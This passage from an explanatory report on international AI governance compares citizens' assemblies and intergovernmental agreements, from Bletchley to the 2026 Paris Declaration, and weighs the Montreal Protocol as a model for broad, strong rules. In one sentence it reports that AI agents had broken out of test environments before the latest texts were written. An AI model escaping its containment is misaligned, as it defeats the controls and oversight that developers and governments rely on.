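| Result | A declaration, presented at the COP26 climate talks in Glasgow | 22 calls to action |

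The 2021 and 2026 assemblies both chose members by lottery. For the 2021 assembly, organisers drew 100 places at random, favouring densely populated areas, and local groups then found people who lived there. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report* describes how members heard from experts and worked in small groups before writing their declaration. Anyone else could hold a community assembly with the same materials, and 1,300 people in at least 41 countries did so, as Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports. For the 2026 assembly, the lottery accounted for geography and demographics, according to Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*.

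These assemblies show that people from dozens of countries can deliberate together online, but there is much less evidence that they can change a decision. Members of the 2021 assembly presented their declaration at its own event on the first day of COP26, where Scotland's first minister also spoke, but negotiators had no duty to answer it. An assembly of about 100 people has one member for every 80 million or so people in the world, and none from most countries. An assembly of that size is better at finding reasons and compromises than at measuring world opinion.

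A coalition supported by the French, Swiss and British governments is preparing to bring 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries into a discussion of AI, a plan it announced at the 2025 Paris summit. Its first trial was an assembly of 70 students, according to Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, to decide how fast frontier AI should advance. Independence would protect the assembly from the parties with the most to gain, but would also leave no one to carry out its decisions. If the assembly called for a one-year pause, the American and Chinese governments could refuse. It would be more realistic to start with a question that an official body has already promised to answer, such as which risks every country should be able to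 test for.

### Breadth against strength

The larger the group of governments, the less they have tended to agree on.

| Agreement or meeting | Governments | United States and China | Most specific result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 | Neither | Developers will have ways to shut down their models, even during training |
| Joint call, September 2026 | 21 and the European Commission | Neither | A demand for mandatory testing before release |
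| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 28 and the EU | Both | Agreement that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 90 | Both | Voluntary initiatives, with no system for tracking them |
| UN Dialogue, July 2026 | More than 160 | Both attended | A summary by the co-chairs |

This is partly because every extra veto makes agreement less likely. Even if each of 193 states had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, there would be only about a 14% chance that all of them would, so diplomats who want unanimity remove anything that might offend somebody. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) likewise describes how the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes agreement harder. The General Assembly can decide by majority, but its resolutions on matters like AI don't bind the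 states that lose the vote.

Size is not the only explanation. The two most specific texts are also the latest, and governments wrote them after AI agents had broken out of test environments. Neither the United States nor China signed them. Leaving out the states with 90% of the computing power probably made agreement easier, but it also meant that fewer laboratories were in countries that had signed.

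None of the five small agreements is legally binding either. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it exempts national security and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. The drafting was also less open than the summits. Euractiv reported in 2023 that negotiators had moved the work to a closed group without civil society at the request of the United States.

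The Montreal Protocol suggests how an agreement could combine strong rules with wide membership. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed it to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and in 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member now belongs. A group of countries could do something similar for AI by agreeing to buy only tested models, letting any country join, and paying for testing centres in the countries that asked in Geneva for help. Countries that joined later should be able to help revise the tests, because otherwise they would be accepting rules written entirely by others.

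The comparison has one large weakness. The United States made more of these chemicals than any other country and pushed for the treaty, partly because its leading manufacturer was developing substitutes. On AI, the American government is the main opponent of international rules, and developers of frontier models have no safer substitute that would earn them as much. A group of buyers could still influence what developers do to get access to their markets, but probably not what developers train or use internally.

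The next attempts at coordination will involve groups of different sizes. The second UN Dialogue, the last session the General Assembly has authorised so far, meets in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its new co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI when his country chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China, India and Brazil. The G20 is small enough to negotiate a specific text and includes the states with most of the computing power. But most of the countries that spoke in Geneva are not members, so Britain would need to consult them before the text is finished.
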